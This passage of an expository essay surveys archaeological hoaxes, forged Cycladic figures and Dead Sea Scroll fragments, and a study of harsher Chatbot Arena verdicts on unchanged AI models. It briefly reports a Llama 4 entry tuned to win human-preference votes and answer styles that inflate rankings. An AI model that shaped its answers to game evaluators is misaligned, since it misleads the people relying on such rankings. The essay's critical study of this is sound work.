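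The authorities removed Kamitakamori from the register of archaeological sites. The Tokyo National Museum took 30 stone tools off display for re-examination, all from an excavation Fujimura had taken part in. Textbook publishers held emergency meetings with their authors, some of whom decided to rewrite their accounts of the Palaeolithic, the Old Stone Age. The earliest firmly established date for people in Japan moved from about 600,000 years ago to between 40,000 and 30,000 years ago.

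### Genuine finds under suspicion

Exposing the hoax created a new risk that archaeologists would reject genuine sites. The Upper Palaeolithic began in Japan roughly 40,000 years ago, and the archaeologist Hiroyuki Satō counts about 30 older sites that have no connection with Fujimura. In *Recent Research on the Early and Middle Palaeolithic in Japan* (2016), Satō complains that many of his colleagues assume no such sites exist. He says they will consider a site only if all its stones are unmistakable tools from a concentrated area where someone could have made them. The stones must also come from a continuous sequence of sediment, such as wind-blown loam.

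Satō objects that only later sites can fully meet these requirements, though they sound like sensible precautions after a fraud. He argues that earlier people in Japan left a different kind of site, similar to those of the same period elsewhere in the world. If he is right, his colleagues will accept earlier sites only if they have the typical features of later ones, so no discovery could change their minds.

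At least one excavation team held back its results. Yoshifumi Wada and his colleagues dug at Ōno, in southern Japan, in 2001, just after the scandal broke, and presented their finds only as "relevant information". Wada and another archaeologist later examined all the stones and identified those they considered tools, which Wada published in 2010. Satō lists the site as about 69,000 years old, give or take 14,000. Nakazawa says continuing criticism made many researchers wary of claiming such early finds even ten years after the scandal.

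However, not all of this caution comes from the hoax. Many archaeologists doubted the Sōzudai stones in the 1960s, before Fujimura had planted anything, and some of today's sceptics may have returned to that older standard. The hoax could also have hurt Sōzudai while it lasted, because the site's rough stones must have looked poor beside Fujimura's finely made tools. But Ikawa-Smith's history doesn't mention anyone who rejected them for that reason.

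Archaeologists still disagree about whether the sites are genuine, so it is not known whether these rejections were wrong. Sceptics hold that people arrived in Japan only after about 40,000 years ago. The 2025 collection *Revelations in Japanese Archaeology*, edited by Seyock, Barnes and Ikawa-Smith, presents Ōno and several other sites as evidence of earlier settlement, but acknowledges that the dates are few and need further support.

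## Antiquities without a findspot: when no clean reference set is left

After the Japanese hoax, archaeologists could still list the sites where Fujimura had never worked. Specialists in some other antiquities can't make such a list, because dealers supplied most of the objects they study and nobody recorded where the objects were dug up.

### What an excavation record adds

An archaeologist who excavates a statuette records which layer it lay in and what lay beside it. These records are evidence of its age that doesn't depend on its appearance. If a statuette with six toes turns up in an undisturbed Bronze Age grave, it is ancient, and experts have to accept that genuine statuettes can have six toes. Some archaeologists call an object with a known findspot grounded, and one without ungrounded.

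Experts accept a statuette with no findspot because it resembles others they have already accepted. It may well be genuine, but if they then use it as evidence for the next one, they are relying on the same judgment twice. To avoid this, they need to know which objects are genuine without judging by style, and a findspot is one of the few ways to do that. A forger can still deceive them by planting finds, as happened at Piltdown and in Japan, but this requires access to the excavation and not just to a saleroom.

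### Marble figures from the Cyclades

In the third millennium BC, people in the Cyclades, a group of Greek islands, carved marble figures. A typical one shows a woman with folded arms and a face blank except for the nose. The figures look like modernist sculpture, and collectors prize them. *The Forger's tale* (Tsirogiannis, Gill and Chippindale, 2022) reports that one sold at Christie's in 2010 for almost $16.9 million.

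Gill and Chippindale (1993), in *Material and intellectual consequences of esteem for Cycladic figures*, studied what this taste had done to the islands and to scholarship. In a passage quoted in *Dreaming of Cycladic Objects*, they connect the figures' new status as art with the looting of cemeteries. Looters were busiest in the 1950s and 1960s, and they left few figures with a findspot. According to Smarthistory's *Consequences of collecting*, trained archaeologists excavated about 200 of well over a thousand figures. The Museum of Cycladic Art's *The function and meaning of the cycladic figurines* gives 40% of about 1,400. The difference is probably due to Keros, an uninhabited island where excavators found 549 pieces of broken figures in one deposit. Without the Keros deposits, only about 9% of the known figures have a reliable findspot.

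Much of what scholars have written about the carvers therefore depends on pieces from the market. The art historian Pat Getz-Preziosi, who later published as Pat Getz-Gentle, grouped figures by style and attributed each group to one ancient carver, or "master". Gill and Chippindale checked how many figures in each group had a secure findspot. They called the eight masters with only one or two such figures "insecure", and used "inadequate" for masters with none. One of the insecure masters, the Stafford Master, later turned out to be a cluster of modern pieces. In Getz-Gentle's 2001 lists, 32 of the 232 figures attributed to named carvers (14%) came from a secure context.

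Sorting by style can't catch this kind of error, since a modern carver has a personal style too. According to Tsirogiannis and his co-authors, three figures attributed to the "Kontoleon Sculptor" came from the same dealer, Nikolas Koutoulakis, who sold both looted antiquities and fakes. Similar figures would have reached the market together whether looters had emptied one cemetery or a single modern workshop had made them.

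Modern work could distort ideas about size just as easily. Very few figures are more than a metre long. One of them, at 1.32 metres, belongs to a collection formed by the American businessman Leonard Stern, which the Metropolitan Museum in New York is showing on loan from Greece. The exhibition catalogue describes it as one of the earliest monumental sculptures in Greece. According to the gallery label, its head and lower legs are of a different marble and are probably modern additions.

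### The harpist and the forger

Figures of musicians are rare, and one of them, the Metropolitan Museum's harpist, has been in dispute for decades. As far as anyone can tell, the type isn't a modern invention. Sotirakopoulou notes in a 2008 article that scholars in 1884 reported Keros as the findspot of a harpist and a flute player now in Athens. But in 2004 John Craxton and Peter Warren argued that Angelos Koutsoupis, a sculptor on the island of Ios, had carved the Metropolitan's harpist for an Athenian dealer shortly before January 1947. They matched the figure with a surviving sketch of his.

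The museum still presents the harpist as genuine. Its curator Seán Hemingway accepts that some scholars doubt it, but sees "compelling reasons" to regard it as an ambitious early work. Getz-Gentle also defends it. She and Saul Weinberg had pointed to a "paint ghost" on the head, a faint trace of lost paint, and argued that forgers didn't know about such traces. Bo Lawergren replied that forgers may be at least as observant as art historians, and that abrasive cleaning might produce the same effect.

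Getz-Gentle also replies more generally that some of her critics rely so heavily on quantifiable data that they struggle to accept anything from outside an authorised excavation. She concedes that no accepted test can prove a figure genuine. Jürgen Thimme, who organised a large exhibition of Cycladic art in Karlsruhe in 1976, thought it legitimate to be sceptical about one-of-a-kind pieces. But he pointed out that such pieces keep extending what people know, because objects survive largely by accident. His argument is serious, since a scholar who rejects everything unfamiliar will never learn that the ancient carvers made something unfamiliar. But the same argument would also justify accepting the work of a forger with an original idea, as Bredius accepted *Emmaus*.

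A more cautious forger gives no such warning. In 2009 and 2010 Tsirogiannis interviewed a man who said he had faked Cycladic figures in the 1980s and 1990s with a partner who painted icons. They collected marble on Naxos and Paros. The partner brushed varnish onto a slab in the outline of a figure, sprinkled it with sugar, spattered it with liquid iron and poured hydrochloric acid over the whole slab. The acid dissolved the bare marble but not the part under the sugar, where it left a brown patina. The two men then carved the details with obsidian, as the ancient carvers had, and polished the figure with hay for days. They based the proportions on replicas from a museum in Athens. Much of that museum's collection has no recorded findspot, so the figures they copied may have had none either.

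The forger said he sold three pieces to George Tsolozidis, a dentist and collector, whose adviser was an expert employed by the Greek state. The adviser reportedly said, "It's obvious that they are original!" Shown photographs of the collection, the forger recognised two figures as his own and thought a third probably was. A 2002 catalogue of the collection dates one of them to between 3200 and 2800 BC.

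Tsirogiannis and his co-authors think the story is probably true, though they admit their reasons are weak. The story doesn't help estimate how many fakes there are, because nobody knows how many figures the man made, and he said other forgers had been more successful. "Because the corpus is corrupt, we do not know how corrupt it is," they write. They hope that fakes will come to look dated, as Friedländer expected of forged paintings. But viewers need enough genuine figures for comparison to notice the difference. If most of the corpus is fake, the fakes will determine what people think a Cycladic figure looks like.

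### New Dead Sea Scrolls

The Dead Sea Scrolls are Jewish manuscripts about two thousand years old from caves near the Dead Sea. Scholars bought many of the first ones too, since local herders had found them and sold them to dealers. But archaeologists then dug in the caves and recovered scraps of some of the same scrolls, which gave those purchases a findspot. Forgers were active early. *Fake Dead Sea Scrolls* (Press, 2025) begins the history in 1952, when someone showed fake fragments to the excavator Roland de Vaux. He described fakes of this kind as meaningless lines of awkward Hebrew, written in modern ink on old skin.

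Later forgers did better. In *Nine Dubious "Dead Sea Scrolls" Fragments from the Twenty-First Century*, Davis, Rabin and colleagues (2017) recount how the Norwegian collector Martin Schøyen asked the dealer Kando in 1993 whether any fragments were still for sale. Kando, who died that year, replied, "Those days are gone!" But new fragments began to appear in 2002, most of them through Kando's family, and there are now more than a hundred. Early in 2009 Schøyen asked for fragments of particular books, including Nehemiah, Samuel and 1 Enoch, an ancient Jewish work outside most Bibles. He acquired pieces of all three that year. Davis and colleagues wonder whether his search inspired "modern scribes", but they don't name a forger.

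The fragments had no documented findspot, so people supplied stories about where they came from. *From Qumran Caves to Swiss Vaults* (Justnes, 2024) recounts that some had supposedly travelled through Bethlehem, Lebanon and Zurich. *Fragments for Sale*, also by Justnes, adds that scholars often crafted these stories themselves and used them to authenticate the fragments. Those scholars were therefore judging the fragments partly on evidence they had produced.

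In 2016 two scholarly editions appeared, one of Schøyen's fragments and one of those in the new Museum of the Bible in Washington. In *Caves of Dispute*, Davis (2017) counts over 30 fragments first published that summer, almost all with no provenance beyond the sellers' word. The editors of the Schøyen volume had left out nine fragments they suspected, without telling readers why, but kept other doubtful ones because the evidence was inconclusive. One editor, Michael Langlois, noticed that some of the handwriting was hesitant and unlike that of the known scrolls. He suggested in the volume that these fragments, "if authentic, may well come from a previously unknown location". Bredius had reasoned similarly about *Emmaus*, but Langlois left open the possibility of forgery. He says he concluded that same year that the museum's fragments were all fake.

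### Confirming the editors

Davis and colleagues examined the nine withheld fragments under microscopes. In several places the ink lay on top of sediment that should have settled over it. On one papyrus the upper layer had partly broken away, and a pen stroke ran across the break onto the layer below, so the papyrus must have been damaged before it was written on. The researchers concluded that all nine were most likely ancient leather or papyrus with modern writing, and they were highly confident about two. Like the lead test on *Emmaus*, this evidence doesn't depend on a reference set.

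The wording was suspicious as well. Scholars who edit a damaged text often guess at missing or corrupt words, and some of the fragments contained what modern editors had guessed. The editors of the standard Hebrew Bible had proposed a change to Nehemiah 3:15 that no manuscript supported, and the Nehemiah fragment appeared to support it. A fragment of 1 Enoch contained a reading that Loren Stuckenbruck had suggested but called uncertain. His suggestion depended on an earlier editor's decision to join two scraps of another scroll, and Langlois had since argued that the scraps didn't belong together. The 1 Enoch fragment also had a small gap where the printed edition leaves room for chapter and verse numbers, which ancient scribes didn't use.

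If scholars had accepted such a fragment, they would have counted it as independent support for the editor's guess, even though the forger had probably copied it from the edition. The fragment would then have contaminated the evidence for the text of the Bible as well as the evidence for the handwriting.

Some of this damage did occur. Somebody posted a picture of the Nehemiah fragment online in 2008. The scholar Emanuel Tov included it in his list of texts from the Judaean Desert, which became the basis for the scrolls modules in Accordance and Logos, two widely used Bible study programs. Davis and colleagues say that four of their nine fragments entered datasets in this way and affected studies of Nehemiah, Tobit and 1 Enoch. In a post quoted by PaleoJudaica's *Justness on the post-2002 DSS-like fragments* (2017), co-author Årstein Justnes wrote that the fragments had "polluted" the software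 and that this had statistical implications. A scholar who has never judged a fragment may be counting the forger's spellings when using either program to check how often a spelling occurs in the scrolls.

### Sixteen out of sixteen

The Museum of the Bible sent five of its sixteen fragments to a German government laboratory, which found in 2018 that all five were probably modern, according to National Geographic's *'Dead Sea Scrolls' at the Museum of the Bible are all forgeries*. The museum then hired Art Fraud Insights, a company run by the investigator Colette Loll, to examine the whole set. In March 2020 her team released a 200-page report, which concluded that none of the sixteen was authentic (CNN, 2020). *Fake Dead Sea Scrolls at the Museum of the Bible* (Biblical Archaeology Review, 2020) explains that the forgers had written on old leather. A test of the leather's age alone could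 therefore have made the fakes look genuine.

The museum kept the forgeries on display and planned a new exhibit about how the fraud worked, according to Christianity Today's *Fake Dead Sea Scrolls Displayed at Museum of the Bible* (2020). Scholars can therefore learn from a labelled set of fakes, which Goodman thought the experts of the 1930s lacked. Researchers on the Cyclades are worse off, because Tsirogiannis and his co-authors asked the Greek Ministry of Culture several times for images of the figures that the forger had identified and couldn't get them.

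The year 2002 no longer reliably separates trusted fragments from suspect ones either. In 2017 Davis and colleagues still described several fragments that Schøyen had bought between 1999 and 2003 as probably authentic. In *More Dubious Dead Sea Scrolls*, Justnes and Rasmussen (2021) questioned four fragments in his collection that had surfaced before 2002. Experts have become stricter, and so far the laboratory evidence supports them.

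### What comparison can't settle

Suppose that 30% of the Cyclades figures on the market have an unusually long neck, and an expert wants to know whether this is a sign of forgery. Let *f* be the share of fakes on the market, *a* the share of genuine figures with long necks, and *b* the share of fakes with them. Then

(1 − *f*)*a* + *fb* = 0.3

We can't determine any of the three unknowns from the market figures alone. There may be no fakes, with long necks on 30% of genuine figures, or every long-necked figure may be a fake.

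Now suppose a modest set of excavated figures is enough to show that *a* is 0.1. Since *b* can't exceed 1, *f* must be at least 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. Of every 100 market figures, 30 have long necks, and at most 7.8 of those can be genuine, so at least 74% of the long-necked figures are fakes. That justifies a fairly strong suspicion of any long-necked figure on the market, where without the excavated set we would have been completely uncertain.

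The same numbers are almost no help in judging figures with ordinary necks. Depending on *f*, anywhere from none to all of them could be fakes. A forger who carefully copies excavated figures will produce fakes with ordinary necks, and collecting more market figures won't help identify them.

The calculation also assumes that looters and archaeologists found similar things. If looters emptied the richest graves first, and those graves contained the long-necked figures, then *a* would be higher for genuine market pieces and long necks might prove nothing. This is Thimme's objection expressed in terms of the calculation, and it is hard to answer because looters don't keep excavation records.

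The scrolls are easier to authenticate, because the older finds provide a large reference set and the ink can show whether someone wrote on an already damaged surface. No comparable test can prove that a marble figure is ancient.

### Rules, lists and laboratories

One remedy is to refuse publication. The *American Journal of Archaeology* generally won't be the first to publish an object that surfaced after the early 1970s without proper documentation. Such rules are mainly meant to discourage looting and are less effective against fakes. Many Cycladic figures surfaced before the cut-off, and one known forger, Angelos Batsalis, had started work by the First World War. The rules also can't stop an object from entering scholarship by another route, as the Nehemiah fragment did through a website.

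The main objection to a ban is that it discards genuine evidence. By the Museum of Cycladic Art's count, 60% of known Cycladic figures didn't come from systematic excavation. A ban would exclude all of these, though many may be real. A strict ban in the 1940s would have kept scholars from studying the first Dead Sea Scrolls. Careful work on documents can sometimes recover part of the information looters destroyed. Sotirakopoulou used archives in Karlsruhe and Athens to study the contents and date of the "Keros Hoard", a group of figures supposedly looted from Keros, even though the provenance and authenticity of much or all of the group are doubtful.

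Tsirogiannis, Gill and Chippindale (2025) are less hopeful. *A Corrupt Cycladic Corpus of Marble Figures* examines how the Getty Museum, Stern and two university museums formed their collections, and concludes that these figures can add nothing to knowledge of the Early Bronze Age Aegean. This seems too strong for a genuine figure, since traces of paint on it could still show how people decorated such figures, but someone would first have to establish that it was genuine.

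Scholars can also work from excavated pieces alone. Colin Renfrew and two other editors did this in a volume on Cycladic sculpture with a recorded context. According to The Art Newspaper, it contains almost 500 images and drawings, mostly of previously unpublished pieces. Part of the clean reference set already existed, but scholars elsewhere couldn't consult it.

Laboratory protocols are another remedy. The epigrapher Christopher Rollston proposed protocols for ancient inscriptions in the early 2000s, warning that forgers had the means to pass the tests. Yet Davis and colleagues point out that in 2010 he still believed there were no forgeries among the Judaean Desert fragments. A protocol helps only if someone thinks to apply it. Even then, Davis and colleagues write, the tests can at best find nothing that contradicts the object's authenticity. Publishing the tests also teaches forgers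 what to avoid, a risk that Davis and colleagues acknowledged and decided to take.

Listing suspect items separately discards less than banning them. *A Database of Post-2002 Dead Sea Scrolls-like Fragments* (Kjeldsberg, Justnes and Deborah, 2024) catalogued the suspect fragments in one place. According to Kjeldsberg's record of the data, it covers each fragment's content, owners, alleged provenance and publication history. By 2024 most scholars believed the fragments were forgeries, but the fragments were still affecting research and both Bible programs.

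Gill and his colleagues propose four lists of Cycladic figures: an archaeologists' corpus, a connoisseurs' corpus, an unresolved corpus and an outcast corpus (Looting Matters, *Towards a Corpus of Cycladic Figures*, 2026). The proposal became urgent in February 2026, when the Museum of Cycladic Art announced a new corpus of figurines and stone vessels, meant to make the dispersed material accessible (*The Corpus of "Cycladic Figurines and Stone Vessels"*, 2026). If the compilers mark which figures were excavated, scholars can do any calculation twice, once with all the figures and once with only the excavated ones. A result that appears only in the first calculation depends on the other figures, which may be fake or may be genuine pieces of a kind that excavators have yet to find.

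## Chatbot Arena: harsher verdicts on models that had not changed

Chatbot Arena has a record of repeated verdicts on unchanged AI models, whereas the Van Meegeren case left none on an unchanged picture. The public website, which opened in April 2023, showed visitors answers from the same models month after month and logged every verdict.

### Blind votes on pairs of answers

A visitor types a prompt, which can be any question or request. The site picks two language models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons. Two pick a winner, the third declares a tie, and the fourth, labelled "both are bad", rejects both answers. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons instead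 of scores because it is hard to hold so many people to one grading scale.

The site uses the votes to rate each model and publishes a ranking. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other, by the same formula that reward models use. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Developers watch the ranking closely. Arena's *How It Works* says that the company now running the site shares some of the voters' feedback with them to help them build better models, and that visitors test models before their release.

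A vote for one of the two answers is a relative verdict, while "both are bad" is an absolute one.

### The same pairs, month after month

Chen and colleagues looked for evaluator drift in the site's public log. They kept only votes on pairs of "frozen" models. A frozen model was either a dated version that its vendor publishes as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or an open-weight model, whose downloadable files stay as they were on release. They excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024.

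Across all votes on the site, the share of "both are bad" hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. But the models had become much better. Going by the ratings, a typical model on the site in August 2024 should score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. If visitors had kept the same standard and asked similar questions, they should have rejected far fewer answers in August 2024.

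To remove the effect of better models, Chen and colleagues compared each pair only with itself. They fitted

*B* = *α*<sub>p</sub> + *βt*

where *B* is the chance that a vote is "both are bad", *α*<sub>p</sub> is a separate starting level for each pair *p*, and *t* is the number of months since May 2023. A weak pair has a high *α*<sub>p</sub> and a strong pair a low one, so the arrival of strong pairs can't affect *β*, which measures how verdicts on the same two models change with time.

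The estimate of *β* was 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Its standard error was 0.18, after allowing for events that affected all votes in a given week. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The direction of the drift is much more certain than its pace. Visitors cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months, so the trend over the whole period comes from joining many short, overlapping records. The few pairs that lasted at least six months rose by 1.10 points a month, and the fourteen long-observed pairs by about 1.5. Chen and colleagues convert their main estimate to about 21 points a year, but the rate for the pairs that lasted at least six months would give about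 13.

### A higher bar and a steady order

In Chen and colleagues' threshold model, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below the threshold. If the threshold rises, some voters who would have picked a winner should choose "both are bad" instead. Votes did shift this way, with the share that picked a winner falling by 1.62 points a month while ties stayed about level.

Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. Chen and colleagues used ratings from the whole period to identify the stronger model in each pair, then tracked its share of the decisive votes. From January to August 2024, the trend in that share was 0.00 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.9 points for the total change over those months. "Both are bad" rose by about 14 points over the same months.

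In 2023 the stronger model's share dropped by as much as 9.4 points before partly recovering. The drop may not mean much, because few people were voting then, and on a small set of early models. But the claim that relative verdicts stayed steady rests on data from 2024.

A rising threshold doesn't guarantee that the stronger model's share of the decided votes stays flat, as Chen and colleagues point out. Suppose 63 of 100 votes pick a winner, and 42 of those (two thirds) go to the stronger model. If 14 of the 63 turned into "both are bad", and those 14 had been toss-ups, seven for each side, the stronger model would be left with 35 of 49 votes, or 71%. Its share would stay at two thirds if the lost votes had favoured it about two to one, like the rest. It could also stay there if the lost votes were closer to toss-ups but voters became a little worse at telling answers apart, and the two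 changes cancelled out. The flat line is consistent with both cases, though it makes a large change in either direction unlikely.

### Harder prompts, different hosting or a new page

Although the models were fixed, visitors may have started asking harder questions, and the companies hosting the models may have run them differently. The site's programmers also kept changing the page. Chen and colleagues re-estimated the trend in 28 ways. Every estimate was positive, and the lowest was 0.97.

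| Votes included or adjustment made | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between the 11 major page changes | 2.61 |
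| Within periods between all 56 page changes | 1.03 |

To adjust for changes in the prompts, they used labels that a single language model had given to every prompt by the same written criteria, so "complex" meant the same in 2023 as in 2024. The adjustment made little difference. But the log doesn't contain the prompts themselves, and the labels could miss a gradual change in them. Chen and colleagues calculate that unmeasured features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole trend. They assume that a full set of controls could explain at most 2.6% of the variation in votes. If it could explain 10%, the unmeasured features would have to matter only 2.7 times as much, which makes the result much less secure.

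A fixed model can also behave differently if its host adds hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this by tracking the length of each model's answers, controlling for the opponent and the prompt's length and language. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct grew by about 6% a month, although its files can't have changed, and claude-3-opus-20240229's answers shrank by about 3% a month. Only eight of the 40 models they checked counted as stable. Among these, the trend was 1.16, clearly positive but about a third lower than the main estimate. Hosting may therefore account for part of the drift, but the eight models cover a different mix of periods, so the difference could have other causes.

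Changes to the page are the least likely explanation. If a redesign had made visitors more likely to choose "both are bad", that button's share should have jumped on the date of the change. At the major changes, the share jumped by an average of 1.6 points up or down, no more than at 36 dates when little had changed. Chen and colleagues had to take the dates from the software's public history, though, and a change may have reached visitors some days later.

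### Regulars and newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because the people rating it change. Early buyers tend to be enthusiasts, and later ones are harder to please. If a change in voters fully explained the harsher verdicts on Chatbot Arena, no individual voter would have become harsher.

Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who appeared in the log over at least a month. When each voter was compared only with their own earlier votes, the rate of rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. Among the 1,292 voters who judged the same pair at least twice, over a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, with a wider margin of error.

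Later newcomers were stricter too. Chen and colleagues compared the first recorded votes of people who arrived at different times. With each later month of arrival, a voter's first verdict on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". By August 2024, that verdict was 11.6 points more likely than in May 2023. These people had apparently not voted on the site before, so they must have brought the higher standard with them, perhaps from using other chatbots.

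The log identifies voters by network address, which makes both results less certain. If several people share an address, a change of voters can look like one voter changing. If a regular gets a new address, their next vote counts as a newcomer's. Large shared networks are probably not the main cause of the rise among returning voters, because the rise was still 1.83 points per month when Chen and colleagues excluded the most active 1% of addresses. They have no similar check for regulars counted as newcomers.

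The quality of the previous pair of models had almost no effect on a voter's next verdict, and in one version of the test a strong previous pair made voters slightly less harsh. Chen and colleagues could treat that quality as random because the site, not the voter, chooses the models. The result fits a reference point that builds up over long experience, as in Helson's adaptation-level theory, better than a brief contrast between one answer and the next.

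The log can't establish that better models raised people's standards. The average rating of the models on the site and the strictness of voters both rose almost in a straight line over the sixteen months, so anything else that grew steadily over the same period, such as press coverage of AI errors, would fit equally well. The votes also don't show whether voters raised their threshold or read more closely, so it remains unclear whether they became better judges.

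### Using frozen models to correct the drift

A company that tracked one of these models by its "both are bad" votes would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse. Of the 18 frozen models with enough votes to test, 17 showed a statistically significant rise in these votes, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month.

Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the drift from each model's results. They measured how verdicts changed from month to month on all the frozen pairs that did not include the model, and subtracted that change from the model's results. Suppose voters rejected both answers in 12% of a model's battles in March and 19% in July. If the share rose by 6 points on the pairs without that model, only 1 point of the model's 7-point rise remains to be explained.

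The correction cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall. Each model's correction used none of that model's own votes, so the method did not guarantee a smaller trend. The correction would not have worked if each model had been drifting for different reasons.

The correction removes any change that affects all the models alike, including both a rise in voters' standards and a general move to harder prompts. Its success is therefore evidence that the drift was shared, but not that it came from the judges. Attributing the drift to the judges depends on the other checks. A stricter anchor would be a set of saved prompts with saved answers, which would hold the task fixed as well as the models.

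A developer who wants to know if a model has broken needs the figure corrected for drift, while one who wants to know if customers are satisfied needs the raw figure, because customers whose needs have grown really are less satisfied. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both. Because of the drift, a developer who pools absolute labels from 2023 and 2024 as training data is also mixing two standards.

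### Stricter about what?

Goodman argued that each Van Meegeren forgery experts accepted as a Vermeer made them more willing to accept the next. Chatbot Arena's voters instead became harder to satisfy as they met newer models, which were mostly better than the old ones. There is no evidence in this record that the voters learned to tolerate flaws in general.

Voters may still have become stricter about the wrong things. Someone who presses "both are bad" doesn't have to give a reason. One visitor may reject two answers because they are false, and another because they look short and plain compared with a newer model's headings and bullet points. The stable ranking of the models doesn't show that the ranking was right, since voters who always chose the longer answer would also produce a very stable one.

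There is good evidence that an answer's length and layout are correlated with winning. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the site's researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the rating formula, so that a model would get less credit for them. Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

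Developers could exploit such preferences. In April 2025 the site said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental entry from the Llama 4 family was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) reported that, in published battles, Llama 4 wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the site also told companies when testing of their models began and under what aliases, which may have made the ranking easier to manipulate.

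However, a preference for well-organised answers isn't necessarily a bias. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from a similar site run by the French government. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after adjustment for length and wording, and the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. But the adjusted ranking didn't agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes, as it should have if style had been misleading the voters. When only formatting was adjusted for, agreement was slightly lower on all seven tests, though none of the differences was statistically clear. Stronger models may simply lay out their answers better.

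*RSI Arena* (2026) reports a similar result on a small scale. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, but human ratings of the ten models still correlated with benchmark progress at 0.73, and at 0.72 after adjusting for style. Voters can favour long answers and still rank models in roughly the right order, at least if the better models also write more.

Citations make a cleaner test than length, because someone can check whether a cited page supports the claim. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, and used a language model to check the citations in some 800 of the conversations. Citations that supported the claim were associated with winning (coefficient 0.285), but irrelevant citations were associated with it almost as strongly (0.273). Many voters seem to have counted the references without opening them.

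How easily style sways a vote seems to depend on who is voting and what they asked. *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, found that voters clearly preferred correctly attributed citations and that length influenced them less than it did voters on Chatbot Arena, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.25. In another set of votes on research questions, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

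Chatbot Arena's founders had found a related weakness early on. They gave 160 battles to graduate students, who checked the facts with a search engine before choosing. The students agreed with the site's visitors in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If visitors overlook the same errors every month, the rankings will be consistent, but models that make those errors will always rank too high.

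None of these studies tracked the influence of style over time, so nobody knows whether voters came to care more about length as they grew stricter. The flat trend in 2024 doesn't answer this, because a growing taste for long answers would help the stronger model in pairs where it wrote more and hurt it where it wrote less, and the two effects could cancel in the overall share. The log records the length of every answer, so someone could check whether the longer answer's advantage within each pair grew from month to month.

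The log also ends in August 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, but later votes are available. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses two public releases, from June–August 2024 and April–July 2025, that include the prompts and answers. If enough frozen pairs appear in both, comparing them could show whether voters kept getting stricter and what the rejected answers had in common. To find out why voters got stricter, Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people work with stronger AI and others with weaker AI, and then everyone rates the same saved answers.

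## Experiments on people who judge or work with AI output

Zhang and colleagues have run part of the experiment that Chen and colleagues propose, by having researchers rate the same saved idea twice, with AI-written ideas around it. But all the researchers saw AI ideas, so there was no comparison group. Other experiments did vary what people saw, mostly in simpler tasks with a known right answer, such as judging faces.

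### Scientists rating one idea twice

The 63 participants worked at Duke University, and a third were faculty. In each round they rated six AI-written ideas and one from a recent paper close to their own field. Zhang and colleagues put all seven into the same template so that the human-written idea wouldn't stand out, and didn't tell participants that this idea would appear again. The median gap between the rounds was 23 days.

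On average, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher out of 10 the second time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01 (P = 0.121), so there may have been no average change. Across eight ways of handling extreme ratings, the rise stayed between 0.31 and 0.48 points, but P ranged from 0.036 to 0.226.

Individual scores moved much more than the average. Retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean everyone gave the same score twice. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to give strong evidence that they had really changed their mind. Participants were least consistent about clarity (0.28) and most consistent about acceptability (0.63).

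The paper's data are much stronger evidence that ratings are unstable than that they drift in one direction, though its title says that scientific judgment drifts over time. None of the weights on the eight criteria changed significantly, so the paper describes them as stable, but a study of this size could have missed a modest change.

### Correcting for a change in the judges

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to the first-round ratings. For each person, the evaluator then chose six ideas from the same pool of 100 that had supplied the first six. The new choices scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the repeated idea gained 0.44 points without any change to it. The researchers therefore subtracted the repeated idea's gain from the 0.29, much as Chen and colleagues used frozen models to correct Arena results, which left about −0.15 points.

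The apparent gain disappears after the correction, but the interval around the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45. That range includes both zero and the original gain of 0.29, so the full original gain could still be real. The two sets of AI ideas also overlapped, and on average 2.8 of the six ideas appeared in both rounds. Among the ideas that differed, the raw gain was 0.57 and the corrected gain was 0.12, which was again not significant. The study therefore gives no good evidence that fitting the evaluator to people's earlier ratings helped, but it doesn't show that it failed.

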